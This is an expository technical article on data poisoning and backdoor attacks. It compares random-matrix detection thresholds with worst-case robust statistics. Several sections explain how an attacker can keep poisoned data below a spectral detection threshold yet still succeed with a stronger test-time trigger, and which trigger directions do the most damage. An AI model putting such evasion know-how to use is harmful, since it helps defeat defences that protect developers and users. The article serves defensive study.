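# Average-case and worst-case models of data poisoning: spiked random matrices and adversarial contamination

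## Two ways to model a poisoned dataset

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples, and a developer unknowingly trains on them, producing a model that misbehaves in a way the attacker wanted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts these attacks by their aim. Availability attacks make the model worse on everything, which ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal. Targeted attacks change the model's output on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor attacks plant a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

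In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) built a simple backdoor into an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They took pictures of planes, turned one pixel near the bottom right corner grey as a trigger, labelled the pictures "bird" and added them to the training set. As few as 250 such images, 5% of the size of one class, were enough to create the backdoor. The trained networks assigned close to 90% of test images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. They still scored about 92–93% on ordinary test images, the same as networks trained on clean data, so a developer who tested only on ordinary images would not notice the backdoor.

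The developer still has the training set, with the 250 images somewhere in it. Random-matrix theory and algorithmic robust statistics both study what someone in that position can work out from the data, but they make very different assumptions about where the 250 images came from.

### Images as points

Both theories treat a training example as a point in a space with many dimensions. An image's raw pixel values give such a point, but defenders usually work with a feature representation, the list of numbers that a trained network computes from the image at one of its later layers. Tran and colleagues found that poisoned images stand out in the learned features but not in the raw pixels, where ordinary photographs vary too much. Their explanation is that the network learns to amplify the trigger because the trigger alone predicts the label.

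The covariance matrix Σ describes how the points of a class spread around their average, the class mean. The variance along the direction of a vector $v$ of length one is $v^\top \Sigma v$. If Σ only stretches $v$, so that $\Sigma v = \lambda v$, then $v$ is an eigenvector of Σ. The stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue and equals the variance along $v$. A perfectly round cloud of points has the same eigenvalue in every direction, while a cigar-shaped cloud has one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector points along the cigar.

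A group of points off to one side changes both the mean and the covariance. When Tran and colleagues added the mislabelled planes to the birds, the mean of the feature vectors moved by 6.2, about 8% of its length of 79. The largest singular value, which measures the spread along the widest direction, rose by about 35%, from 1,194 to 1,613.

### Poison from a fixed law

The average-case model gives the poison a probability distribution. In the simplest version, clean points come independently from $N(0, \sigma^2 I)$, a round Gaussian cloud with variance σ² in every direction. Poisoned points make up a fraction ε of the data and come independently from $N(\Delta, \sigma^2 I)$, the same cloud shifted by a fixed vector Δ. Centring the clean cloud at zero is a convenience, since the defender does not know the centre.

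The vector Δ stands for whatever the poisoned examples have in common. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, start from pure Gaussian noise, label half the points −1 and half +1, then add a vector $\alpha v$ to some of the −1 points and flip their labels. Here $v$ is the direction of the trigger and α its strength, so Δ is $\alpha v$. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, give the two classes means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared general covariance matrix. Adding the trigger moves a poisoned point from around $-\mu$ to around $\alpha v - \mu$, and its label becomes +1. Genuine members of the +1 class lie around $\mu$, so the gap is $\Delta = \alpha v - 2\mu$. In the photograph example, a mislabelled plane differs from the birds both because it has a grey pixel and because it is a plane.

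Both papers work in the proportional regime, the limit in which the dimension d and the sample size n grow together with d/n fixed. Flynn and colleagues trained logistic regression on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison, and the results closely tracked both their formulas and the results on matching Gaussian data. This is decent evidence for the Gaussian assumption when the trigger is a fixed patch, but it does not test an attacker who varies the poison.

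Because every poisoned point has the same shift, poisoning increases the variance of the data along Δ. This direction of high variance is the spike. Random-matrix theory can be used to calculate the detection threshold, which is how strong the spike must be to show up in a finite sample.

The two theories are easier to compare using one example, with d = 512 features, n = 5,000 points of one class, ε = 0.05 and σ = 1. This gives 250 poisoned points, 4,750 clean ones and a ratio d/n of about 0.10. ResNet-18, a common image network, computes 512 features just before its output. The class size follows CIFAR-10, although Tran and colleagues added their poison on top of the 5,000 clean images instead of counting it among them.

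### Poison from an adversary with a budget

In robust statistics, the attacker can set up to a fraction ε of the data points to any values, rather than drawing them from a fixed distribution. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines three versions of this attacker, of increasing power, which differ in how much the attacker knows when choosing the points.

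- In Huber contamination the attacker picks one distribution $Q$. Each point then comes from the clean distribution with probability 1−ε and from $Q$ otherwise. The number of poisoned points is itself random: in the running example it is 250 on average, give or take about 15.
- In oblivious contamination the attacker fixes εn positions in the dataset, and the exact points to put there, before the clean sample exists. The poisoned points can now depend on one another. The attacker could, for instance, arrange them in pairs that balance around the centre.
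- In strong contamination the clean sample comes first. The attacker inspects all n points, removes any εn of them and substitutes arbitrary others.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) calls strong contamination a semi-random model, because nature draws the clean data and an adversary then edits them. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) points out that this adversary can see the sample and remove points as well as add them, whereas Huber's attacker can only add points without seeing the sample. Removal alone can do harm, since deleting the 250 clean points furthest out in some direction shifts the average the other way. An oblivious attacker, who fixed the positions in advance, can only remove clean points at random.

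Real poisoning often falls between these definitions. Someone who uploads pictures to the web can usually see what is already there but cannot take it down. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) describe such an attacker, who inspects the clean sample and then only adds to it. They say the security literature commonly calls this data poisoning. NIST uses the term more broadly, to include modifying existing examples.

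The meaning of "oblivious" also varies between papers. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026), the oblivious counterpart of strong contamination lets the attacker replace the clean distribution with any other within total variation distance ε, so no event's probability changes by more than ε. This attacker can remove a chosen tail of the clean distribution, which the oblivious attacker of Canonne and colleagues cannot do.

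### "A typical draw" and "every poison"

Huber's attacker can choose $Q = N(\Delta, \sigma^2 I)$, which is the Gaussian poison of the average-case model, so the two theories can describe the same dataset. Their guarantees differ in that an average-case guarantee holds for a typical draw from this distribution, while a worst-case guarantee holds for every poison within the budget.

Symbols make the difference exact. Fix a defence, let $D$ be the clean distribution, and let $f(S')$ equal 1 if the attacker succeeds on the dataset $S'$ and 0 otherwise. The attacker's chance of success is then

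$$\text{average-case:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim ((1-\varepsilon)D + \varepsilon N(\Delta,\sigma^2 I))^n}\,[f(S')]$$

$$\text{Huber:}\quad \sup_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim ((1-\varepsilon)D + \varepsilon Q)^n}\,[f(S')]$$

$$\text{strong:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{S \sim D^n}\Big[\sup_{S' \in C_\varepsilon(S)} f(S')\Big]$$

where $C_\varepsilon(S)$ contains every dataset that differs from $S$ in at most εn points, and "sup" means the best the attacker can do. Blanc and Valiant use this notation to separate an attacker who commits first from one who looks first. With the supremum outside the expectation, a single choice of $Q$ has to serve for all samples. With the supremum inside, the attacker tailors the poison to the sample at hand. The average-case line has no supremum. Some chance remains even under strong contamination, since the clean data are still a random draw: in the wording of Diakonikolas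 and Kane, the algorithm must succeed with high probability over the clean sample, for any corruption of it.

The average-case attacker has some choices. Flynn and colleagues vary the strength and direction of the trigger and work out which settings do the most damage. But these choices only set Δ, and the poison remains a single Gaussian cloud. The model's theorems don't cover an attacker who splits the 250 points into two groups on opposite sides of the clean data, or who gives each point its own centre.

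How much this matters depends on whether anyone is searching for the bad case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which deals with attacks on a model's inputs after training. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an adversary does not sample at random. But a bound that covers every poison may be very pessimistic about the poison that is present, and the average-case model can give exact answers where a worst-case analysis often gives only orders of magnitude.

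### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Statistics and security papers use "adaptive" to mean different things. In statistics, an adaptive adversary sees the sample before choosing the corruption. Kamath uses the word this way, as do Blanc and Valiant. In security, an adaptive adversary "adapts to what the defender has done", in the words of Carlini and colleagues. NIST similarly uses "adaptive attacks" for attacks that explicitly account for the attacker's knowledge of the mitigations. The terms "sample-aware" and "defence-aware" distinguish the two meanings.

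An attacker can have one kind of awareness without the other. Canonne and colleagues let their oblivious attacker know both the algorithm and the clean distribution, so it is defence-aware but not sample-aware. Tran and colleagues give their attacker access to the training data and knowledge of the network's architecture and training procedure, but they do not mention knowledge of the defence in describing the threat model. A claim that a method "withstands adaptive attacks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which community it comes from.

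Security researchers assume, at a minimum, that an attacker knows the defence, following Kerckhoffs' principle that the workings of a defence will not stay secret. A worst-case guarantee automatically covers such an attacker, because a defence that works against every $Q$ also works against the $Q$ that somebody would design after reading its code. An average-case guarantee does not assure this protection, because a defence-aware attacker may well pick poison of a different shape from the one the model assumes.

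### Detecting, identifying, estimating

A defender might want to detect whether the data is poisoned, identify which points are poisoned, or accurately estimate some quantity, such as the mean of the clean points, despite the poison.

A detection problem has a yes-or-no answer. For mixtures of Gaussian clouds, *Curse of Heterogeneity* (2018) treats detection as easier than clustering the points or estimating the centres of the clouds, because if no test can detect that there are two clouds, no method can consistently sort the points into them. Canonne and colleagues study how to test whether the *clean* data have mean zero, treating the poison as a nuisance. A defender who wants to know whether there is any poison has a different problem.

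Poisoned points can be hard to identify even when they do considerable damage. Suppose that Δ has length 6.4 in the running example. The poison then moves the class average by 0.05 × 6.4 = 0.32, about as much as sampling error does. In 512 dimensions, noise alone typically puts a clean point 22.6 from the centre, and a poisoned one lies about 23.5 away. Discarding everything beyond 23.5 would remove roughly half the poison along with nearly 500 clean points. A defender who knew the direction of Δ could instead measure each point along it and discard those more than halfway along Δ, which would remove nearly all the poison and only about three clean points. The main difficulty is finding that direction, so many defences use a filter, which examines the top eigenvector and removes the points furthest out along it.

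An estimator of the mean can be accurate without identifying every poisoned point. Diakonikolas and Kane observe that outliers scattered in random directions at a typical distance from the centre may be impossible to tell from clean data, but that their effects on the average largely cancel. In the running example, 250 points placed 22.6 from the centre in random directions move the average by about 0.07, whereas the same number placed at that distance in a single direction move it by 1.13. The estimator therefore has to deal with points that shift the average in the same direction, but can leave the scattered ones in the dataset.

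## The average-case view: poison as a random group with a common shift

If the poison follows a fixed probability distribution, a defender can calculate how far 250 poisoned points must be shifted from 4,750 clean ones to be detectable from the covariance matrix, and an attacker can calculate how often the trigger will work. Random-matrix theory gives both answers with exact constants in the limit of large datasets, and simulations can test them. With a bound that holds only up to an unspecified constant, neither could distinguish a shift of length 2.6, which is at the edge of detectability in the running example, from one of length 26, which would be obvious.

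### From a common shift to a spike

Write a data point as $x = b\Delta + g$. The noise $g$ has covariance $\sigma^2 I$, and $b$ equals 1 for a poisoned point and 0 for a clean one. Since $b$ and $g$ are independent, their covariances add. The variance of $b$ is ε(1−ε), so

$$\Sigma = \sigma^2 I + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top .$$

The variance rises to $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ along Δ and stays at σ² in every perpendicular direction. With σ = 1 and a shift of length 6.4, the running example has variance 2.95 along Δ and 1 in every perpendicular direction.

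A defender who knew Σ exactly could detect any shift, because only one direction would have extra variance. But the defender has only the sample covariance, which is noisy. With 512 features and 5,000 points of pure noise, every true eigenvalue is 1, yet the sample eigenvalues range from about 0.46 to 1.74. A direction with true variance 1.3 can go undetected among them.

### The detection threshold

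Set σ = 1, and write γ for d/n and $\ell = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ for the strength of the spike. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered that the largest sample eigenvalue changes behaviour abruptly as ℓ grows. Li (2025), in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models*, states the result as follows for the proportional regime:

- If $\ell \le \sqrt{\gamma}$, the largest sample eigenvalue tends to $(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2$, the same value as for pure noise, and its eigenvector becomes orthogonal to the spike.
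- If $\ell > \sqrt{\gamma}$, the largest sample eigenvalue tends to $(1+\ell)(1+\gamma/\ell)$, which is larger, and its eigenvector keeps some overlap with the spike.

The squared overlap, meaning the squared cosine of the angle between the top eigenvector and Δ, tends to

$$\frac{1-\gamma/\ell^2}{1+\gamma/\ell}.$$

This value follows from a lemma that Granziol and Flynn prove for a different purpose. Let the data matrix $Z$, with one column per point, be Gaussian noise plus $\sqrt{n\ell}\,v u^\top$, where $v$ and $u$ are fixed vectors of length one. Then

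$$v^\top\Big(\tfrac{1}{n} ZZ^\top - zI\Big)^{-1} v \;\to\; \frac{m(z)}{1+\ell\,(1+z\,m(z))},$$

where $m(z)$ is a known function that encodes the eigenvalues of pure noise. The left-hand side blows up when $z$ reaches an eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with $v$, and the coefficient of the blow-up is the squared overlap. Setting the denominator on the right to zero gives the eigenvalue $(1+\ell)(1+\gamma/\ell)$, and the residue there gives the overlap.

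The lemma also fits the poison better than the theorem does. In Li's model, each data point contains a Gaussian multiple of the spike direction, but in the poisoned data the multiplier $b$ is 0 or 1. The lemma allows any fixed vector $u$, so the entries of $u$ can mark which points carry the shift. Subtracting the sample mean then changes the strength from $\varepsilon\|\Delta\|^2$ to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$. The threshold doesn't depend on Gaussian noise either. Dumitriu, Flynn and Wang (2026), in *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model*, note that later work extended the theorem to data with finite fourth moments.

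In the running example, $\sqrt{\gamma}$ is 0.32 and ε(1−ε) is 0.0475, so the threshold is a shift of length $\sqrt{0.32/0.0475} \approx 2.6$. The table gives the limiting values at and above this threshold. The last two columns are for a defender who knows Δ and flags every point more than halfway along it.

| Length of Δ | Spike strength ℓ | Largest sample eigenvalue | Squared overlap | Poisoned points caught (of 250) | Clean points flagged (of 4,750) |
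|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.32 | 1.74 | about 0 | 226 | 460 |
| 3.0 | 0.43 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 233 | 317 |
| 4.0 | 0.76 | 2.00 | 0.73 | 244 | 108 |
| 6.4 | 1.95 | 3.10 | 0.92 | 250 | 3 |

At the threshold, the two groups overlap heavily. Even if a defender knows the direction of the shift, the midpoint cut flags about two clean points for every poisoned one. So a defender may be able to show that a dataset contains poison without being able to remove it cleanly.

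The threshold length is $\gamma^{1/4}/\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many data points. Cutting the poison from 5% to 1% of the 5,000 points raises the threshold from 2.6 to 5.7.

This threshold applies to one method, which looks at the top eigenvalue and eigenvector. Li reports that for Gaussian multipliers and some simple, dense spike directions, no test can reliably detect the spike below it. If the spike has few enough non-zero entries, an exhaustive search can sometimes succeed there, but it takes an impractical amount of computation. A small patch trigger is sparse in this sense when the data are raw pixels. Poisoning also has a 0-or-1 multiplier instead of a Gaussian one, so the impossibility results do not automatically cover it.

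### How much harm the poison does

Granziol and Flynn use ridge regression to connect a visible spike in the data to a successful backdoor in the model trained on them. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector β. Their clean features are pure noise and their clean labels are arbitrary, so the poison is the only thing to learn. The attack succeeds if the trained model gives a positive output for a fresh noise point with the trigger $\alpha v$ added. Without poison this happens 50% of the time.

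With unlimited data and no penalty, the solution takes two lines. The best weights are $\beta = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[yx]$. Clean points contribute nothing to $\mathbb{E}[yx]$, because their features average zero whatever their label. Poisoned points have label +1 and average feature vector $\alpha v$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[yx] = \varepsilon\alpha v, \qquad \mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = I + \varepsilon\alpha^2 vv^\top, \qquad \beta = \frac{\varepsilon\alpha}{1+\varepsilon\alpha^2}\,v .$$

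The average output on a triggered point is therefore $\varepsilon\alpha^2/(1+\varepsilon\alpha^2)$.

Granziol and Flynn derive a formula for finite samples in the proportional regime. For a vanishing penalty and d < n, it gives an average output exactly twice this value. That cannot be right for strong triggers, because the output would approach 2 although every poisoned point has label 1. The error is in the proof, which writes the new labels as the old labels plus 2 for each poisoned point, then drops the old-label term because the old labels balance over the whole dataset. But every poisoned point had old label −1, and the contribution of these labels cancels half of the result. The later theory of Flynn and colleagues gives the halved value when the two classes have the same mean. The correction applies at every penalty strength.

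The variance formula survives the same check. With $a = \varepsilon\alpha^2$, it rearranges to

$$s^2 = \frac{\varepsilon a}{(1+a)^2} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon a}{1+a}\Big).$$

The first term comes from the trigger weight multiplying noise in the test point. The second comes from weights that the regression fitted to arbitrary labels. It is much larger than the first in the running example, but it disappears when n is much larger than d. The attack succeeds with probability $\Phi\big(\tfrac{a}{1+a}/s\big)$, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. These formulas assume round Gaussian features, clean labels unrelated to the features, and one fixed $\alpha v$ added to every poisoned point.

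The theory predicts that success rises linearly with the poison fraction ε while ε is small, then levels off. Halving the mean does not change this. Granziol and Flynn found the same general shape on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. With a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, success went from 77% at 0.1% poison to 90% at 0.3% and 95% at 1%. However, lowering the learning rate from 0.03 to 0.01 cut success at 0.1% poison from 77% to 2%. The regression formula has no term for the learning rate, so it matches the shape of the curve but does not predict the point at which a real network becomes vulnerable.

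### Can an attack succeed below the threshold?

We can answer this for the toy model by applying the corrected formula to the running example, treated as a whole training set of 5,000 points with arbitrary clean labels. At the detection threshold, α = 2.6, a triggered point gets an average output of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.35, and the attack succeeds 76% of the time. The uncorrected formula gives 93%, which would look like a working backdoor.

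There is also a general ceiling. The squared ratio of mean to standard deviation is

$$\frac{a^2}{\varepsilon a + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}(1+a)\big(1+(1-\varepsilon)a\big)},$$

which increases with $a$. At the threshold $(1-\varepsilon)a = \sqrt{\gamma}$, and substituting this shows that the ratio stays below 1 for every d < n and every ε up to one half. Without a penalty, then, a spike below the threshold never gives a success rate above Φ(1), about 84%. A penalty can help the attacker a little: in the running example, a very heavy one raises success at the threshold from 76% to about 84%.

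The ceiling applies when the attacker uses the same trigger strength in training and at test time, but an attacker can use a stronger trigger at test time. Suppose the poisoned training points carry a trigger of strength 2.5, which keeps the spike just below the threshold. A test-time trigger of strength 5 then succeeds 91% of the time, and one of strength 10 succeeds 99.7% of the time. The defender's dataset contains only the weak trigger, so in this model an attack can be almost certain to work even though the covariance matrix of the training data looks like noise.

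This is less alarming than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the covariance matrix ignores the labels. If a defender looks only at the 2,750 points labelled +1, which include all 250 poisoned ones, the threshold falls to about 2.3. The attacker can respond by training with a trigger of strength 2.2, which still gives 90% success with a test trigger of strength 5. Second, the clean labels are arbitrary, so the trigger doesn't have to outweigh features that indicate the other class, as it would in a real dataset.

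### Looking for the trigger in the trained model

The trained weights depend on the labels, so they can show a trigger that is not visible in the covariance matrix. If the strength-2.5 trigger above were a single feature, its weight would be about 0.095, more than six times the typical size of the other 511 weights. Granziol and Flynn look for triggers in the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. For linear regression with one output, this matrix is proportional to $\beta\beta^\top$, so its top eigenvector is parallel to the weight vector $\beta$.

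They tested this on MNIST by adding a 2×2 patch to 10% of the images of digits other than 0 and labelling them 0. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 88.24% to 87.75%, while the trigger worked on 79.8% of the images that both the clean and the poisoned model otherwise classified correctly. The patch was clearly visible in the Hessian's top eigenvector. On CIFAR-10, as they lowered the poison fraction, the trigger disappeared from the top eigenvector well before the attack stopped working.

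*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) offers an explanation using kernel ridge regression, in which the output depends on how similar an input is to each training point. If a tight cluster of poison changes the output at a triggered input by δ, the resulting spike in the Hessian is $R\delta^2$, where $R$ depends on the similarity function. For a linear model, $R$ is a constant of order one, and there is no built-in lag between the poison doing harm and becoming visible in the Hessian. For a Gaussian-shaped similarity function with length scale $L$, $R = r^2/L^4$, where $r$ is the distance from the triggered input to the poison cluster. As $r$ shrinks, the spike vanishes but the poison keeps its full effect on the output.

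The proof assumes that the poisoned points are near-copies of one another and that they dominate the output at the trigger. Granziol shows that a trained CIFAR-10 network moves triggered images close to the target class in its features, but does not quantify how far the network departs from these assumptions. The result also concerns whether a trigger is visible in the Hessian, whereas the detection threshold concerns whether it causes a spike in the data. In a nonlinear model, either can happen without the other.

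### Stronger triggers can do less harm

In the toy model the weight on the trigger is $\varepsilon\alpha/(1+\varepsilon\alpha^2)$, which rises with α, peaks at $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and then falls. The regression only has to output about 1 on the poisoned points, and when the trigger is very strong a small weight achieves that. Flynn and colleagues show that the same thing happens with real class structure. They keep the test trigger at a fixed strength $\alpha_{\text{test}}$, since practical limits such as the size of a sticker on a stop sign constrain it, and let the attacker choose the training strength α. Attack success is then

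$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,h_v - h_\mu}{s}\right),$$

where $h_v$ is the model's weight along the trigger, $h_\mu$ measures how strongly the model responds to the genuine class difference, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the output. As α grows, $h_v$ peaks and declines while $h_\mu$ rises, so attack success peaks at a finite training strength.

In the toy version of the running example, the trigger weight peaks at α = 4.5, where the spike is far above the threshold and the squared overlap is 0.80. An attacker who maximises the trigger weight is therefore easy to detect. But the weight is fairly flat near its peak, and at α = 2.5 it is still 85% of the maximum. With a test trigger of strength 5, an attacker who lowers α to 2.5 to hide reduces the success rate from 94% to 91%.

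Class structure makes the poison harder to hide, because the shift becomes $\Delta = \alpha v - 2\mu$ and the $2\mu$ part remains even without a trigger. If the clean covariance is the identity, $\mu$ has length 1, and $v$ is perpendicular to $\mu$, the shift reaches the threshold of 2.6 for a class of 5,000 points at a trigger strength of only about 1.7. If $\mu$ is longer than 1.3, the wrong labels alone produce a visible spike.

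Flynn and colleagues also find that the most damaging direction is the one in which the clean data vary least. Clean examples give the classifier little information in that direction, so they do little to oppose a weight along the trigger. How easy such a trigger is to see depends on whether the defender knows the clean covariance. In the raw covariance, the variance along the trigger may still be far below that of ordinary directions even after the poison adds to it, and then the top eigenvector will miss it. A defender who knows the clean covariance can rescale the data so that the clean examples have variance 1 in every direction. The shift then has length α divided by the clean standard deviation along $v$, so it is largest and easiest to see in the most damaging direction.

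The third effect concerns clean accuracy, which rises as the training trigger gets stronger. The model can separate strongly marked poison with little adjustment, and what it learns about the real classes suffers less. Theory for n much larger than d misses this. In that limit the size of $h_\mu$ largely cancels out of clean accuracy, because the output's variance grows in proportion. With finite data there is an additional noise floor, and a larger $h_\mu$ helps the classifier overcome it. For CIFAR-10 planes and cars, where d/n is about 0.32, the calculation attributes 19.7% of the output variance to this floor. (The paper gives the poison fraction for this calculation as 5% in one place and 10% in another.)

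The theorems do not all cover the same cases:

- **Squared loss, proportional regime.** The unique peak in $h_v$, the rise in $h_\mu$ and the lowest-variance result assume two Gaussian classes with a shared, bounded covariance C, bounded class means and less than half the data poisoned. The trigger must also be asymptotically orthogonal to $\mu$ and to $C^k\mu$ for every k.
- **Logistic and similar losses, proportional regime.** The data assumptions are the same, and the loss must keep decreasing and flatten out quickly enough. The theorem proves that $h_v$ has a maximum at a finite strength and, for logistic loss, decays at least as fast as $\log\alpha/\alpha$. It does not identify the worst direction.
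- **The same losses with n much larger than d.** If the orthogonality is exact, the trained model approaches the one that minimises the loss without its poisoned term as α grows. Showing that $h_\mu$ starts out lower requires $\mu$ to be an eigenvector of C. For the rise in between, the authors prove only what a single step of gradient descent does.

No theorem covers deep networks, so Flynn and colleagues ran experiments on one. They trained ResNet-18 on the planes and cars with 5% poison and a 2×2 corner patch, using 20 training strengths from 0 to 1.5 and a test strength of 0.5, and averaged the results over 25 runs. As the training strength increased, clean accuracy rose, while attack success peaked and then fell. In a separate test, they fixed both strengths at 0.5 and used 20 different eigenvectors of the clean covariance as triggers. The low-variance eigenvectors worked best. The theory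 predicts these patterns, and a cruder analysis would have given little reason to look for them.

This attacker chooses only α and $v$, so "most damaging" means most damaging among single directions of a given strength. Flynn and colleagues leave non-uniform poisoning for future work. Granziol and Flynn also exclude attacks such as warping, which distorts each image differently and so gives the poison no common shift.

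## The worst-case view: any poison, up to a fixed fraction

The theorems about a common shift don't cover an attacker who warps each image differently or splits the 250 points into several groups. The worst-case model covers both attacks, because its only assumption about the poison is that it makes up at most a fraction ε of the data. Its other assumptions concern the clean points. This is the best reason to use the model, since an attacker who knows about the defence can choose the shape of the poison but has far less control over what ordinary photographs look like.

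The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* argues for the worst-case model by comparing it with two alternatives. Treating errors as random works only if the defender understands their source well enough to model it. Assuming that every error is small fails if even a few are large. An algorithm that tolerates arbitrary values in a small fraction of the points doesn't require the defender to understand the source of the errors or assume that they are all small.

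The defender must assume something about the clean data, since a distant point could be either an error or a rare genuine example. In an extreme case from Diakonikolas and Kane, the defender knows only that a single value has probability ε, that no other value ever repeats, and that the repeating value is the mean. Without poison, the defender can find the mean exactly by waiting for a value to repeat. An attacker who can corrupt an ε fraction of the data can delete every copy of that value, leaving no information about the mean. The theory's main example therefore makes the much stronger assumption that clean points come from $N(\mu, I)$, and the goal is to estimate the unknown mean $\mu$.

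### Robust estimates that took too long to compute

*Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) traces the subject to John Tukey and Peter Huber in the early 1960s, and credits Huber with settling the one-variable Gaussian case. In one dimension the median works well. If a fraction $\varepsilon = 5\%$ of the points are poison and all of them lie far to the right, the median moves to the point $x$ where $(1-\varepsilon)\Phi(x) = 1/2$, which is 0.066 standard deviations from the true centre no matter how far out the poison is.

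Taking the median of each coordinate separately does not extend this success to many dimensions. Suppose the attacker in the running example puts all 250 points at (1, 1, …, 1), which is 22.6 from the centre, about as far as a typical clean point. Each coordinate's median moves by only 0.066, but over 512 coordinates this adds up to an error of 1.49, which is larger than the ordinary mean's error of 1.13. The error of the geometric median, which minimises the total distance to the data points, can also grow with $\sqrt{d}$.

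Tukey proposed a better generalisation of the median, a point that lies close to the middle of the data in every direction. Its error stays proportional to ε in any dimension, but computing it is NP-hard in general. The known way to match its accuracy, by checking enough directions, takes time that grows like $2^d$, which is about $10^{154}$ for 512 features. Huber concluded that such estimators "break down by failing to give a timely answer" and doubted that theorems would help.

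Two groups independently found efficient algorithms in 2016. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm whose error depends on ε but not on the dimension. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) gives one whose error grows with the dimension $d$ only like $\sqrt{\log d}$, a factor of about 2.5 for 512 features.

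Lai and colleagues first discard extreme outliers, which limits the total variance that the remaining poison can add. The poison then cannot inflate the variance in most directions at once, so the sample mean is accurate in the half of the space where the variance is lowest. The algorithm keeps the sample mean as its estimate in that half and repeats the process in the other half. After nine halvings of 512 dimensions, one direction remains, and the algorithm takes the median along it. They report that their code takes a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points in 500 dimensions, which is almost exactly the size of the running example.

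### Moving the mean adds variance

Both algorithms exploit the same fact. Suppose the poison moves the mean by η along some direction $v$. Since it makes up only a fraction ε of the data, the poisoned points must lie η/ε further along $v$ than the clean ones on average. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so the poison adds at least about

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\eta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

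to the variance along $v$. To move the mean by 0.3 with 5% poison, an attacker needs an average displacement of 6, which adds about 1.8 to a variance that was 1.

This is slightly too high, because the poison replaces some clean points and shifts the mean towards itself. The exact minimum total variance is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 2.66. An attacker reaches it by giving all 250 points the same coordinate along $v$.

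The Gaussian poison of the average-case model comes close to this minimum. With a shift of length 6.4, η is 0.32 and the variance along Δ is 2.95, while no poison with the same effect on the mean could bring the variance below 2.90. If the attacker's aim is to move the mean and the clean points stay unchanged, replacing the common Gaussian shift with another poison would therefore reduce this variance very little.

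If no direction has unusual variance, the mean must be nearly right. High variance doesn't imply that the mean has moved, though. If the attacker puts 125 points at a distance of 10 on one side of the mean and 125 at the same distance on the other, the variance rises by about 5 and the mean stays where it was. To prove the first claim, the defender needs to know how far the clean points can depart from the ideal Gaussian, especially after an attacker has deleted some of them.

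### Stability of the clean sample

Deletions matter because they can hide poison. An attacker who removes clean points from both ends of the distribution lowers the variance, and can then add poison until the variance returns to normal. Stability limits how far deletions can lower the variance, and therefore how much poison they can hide.

Let $S$ be the clean sample. It is (ε, δ)-stable if, for every direction $v$ of length one and every subset $A$ containing at least a fraction 1−ε of its points,

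$$\Big|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A} v\cdot(x-\mu)\Big| \le \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Big|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}\big(v\cdot(x-\mu)\big)^2 - 1\Big| \le \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

In words, deleting any ε fraction of the points leaves the sample mean within δ of the true mean and the variance within δ²/ε of 1, in every direction.

For Gaussian data, the worst deletions remove the tails. At ε = 0.05 and with unlimited data, cutting off the top 5% along some direction moves the mean by 0.109, and cutting off 2.5% at each end reduces the variance from 1 to 0.76. δ = 0.11 covers both changes, since δ²/ε = 0.11²/0.05 ≈ 0.24. For general ε, the outermost ε fraction of a Gaussian lies about $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ from the centre, up to a constant, so δ is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$.

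Once the clean sample is stable, the rest of the argument about the mean's accuracy uses no probability. It holds for every corrupted dataset $S'$ that differs from $S$ in at most εn points, including one an attacker designed after inspecting $S$. This is how the proofs handle the supremum inside the expectation in the definition of strong contamination.

Suppose the top eigenvalue of the corrupted data is at most 1 + λ. Let $\mu_A$ be the mean of the surviving clean points and $\mu_E$ the mean of the poison. The covariance splits into three parts:

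$$\Sigma_{S'} = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_A + \varepsilon\Sigma_E + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(\mu_A-\mu_E)(\mu_A-\mu_E)^\top.$$

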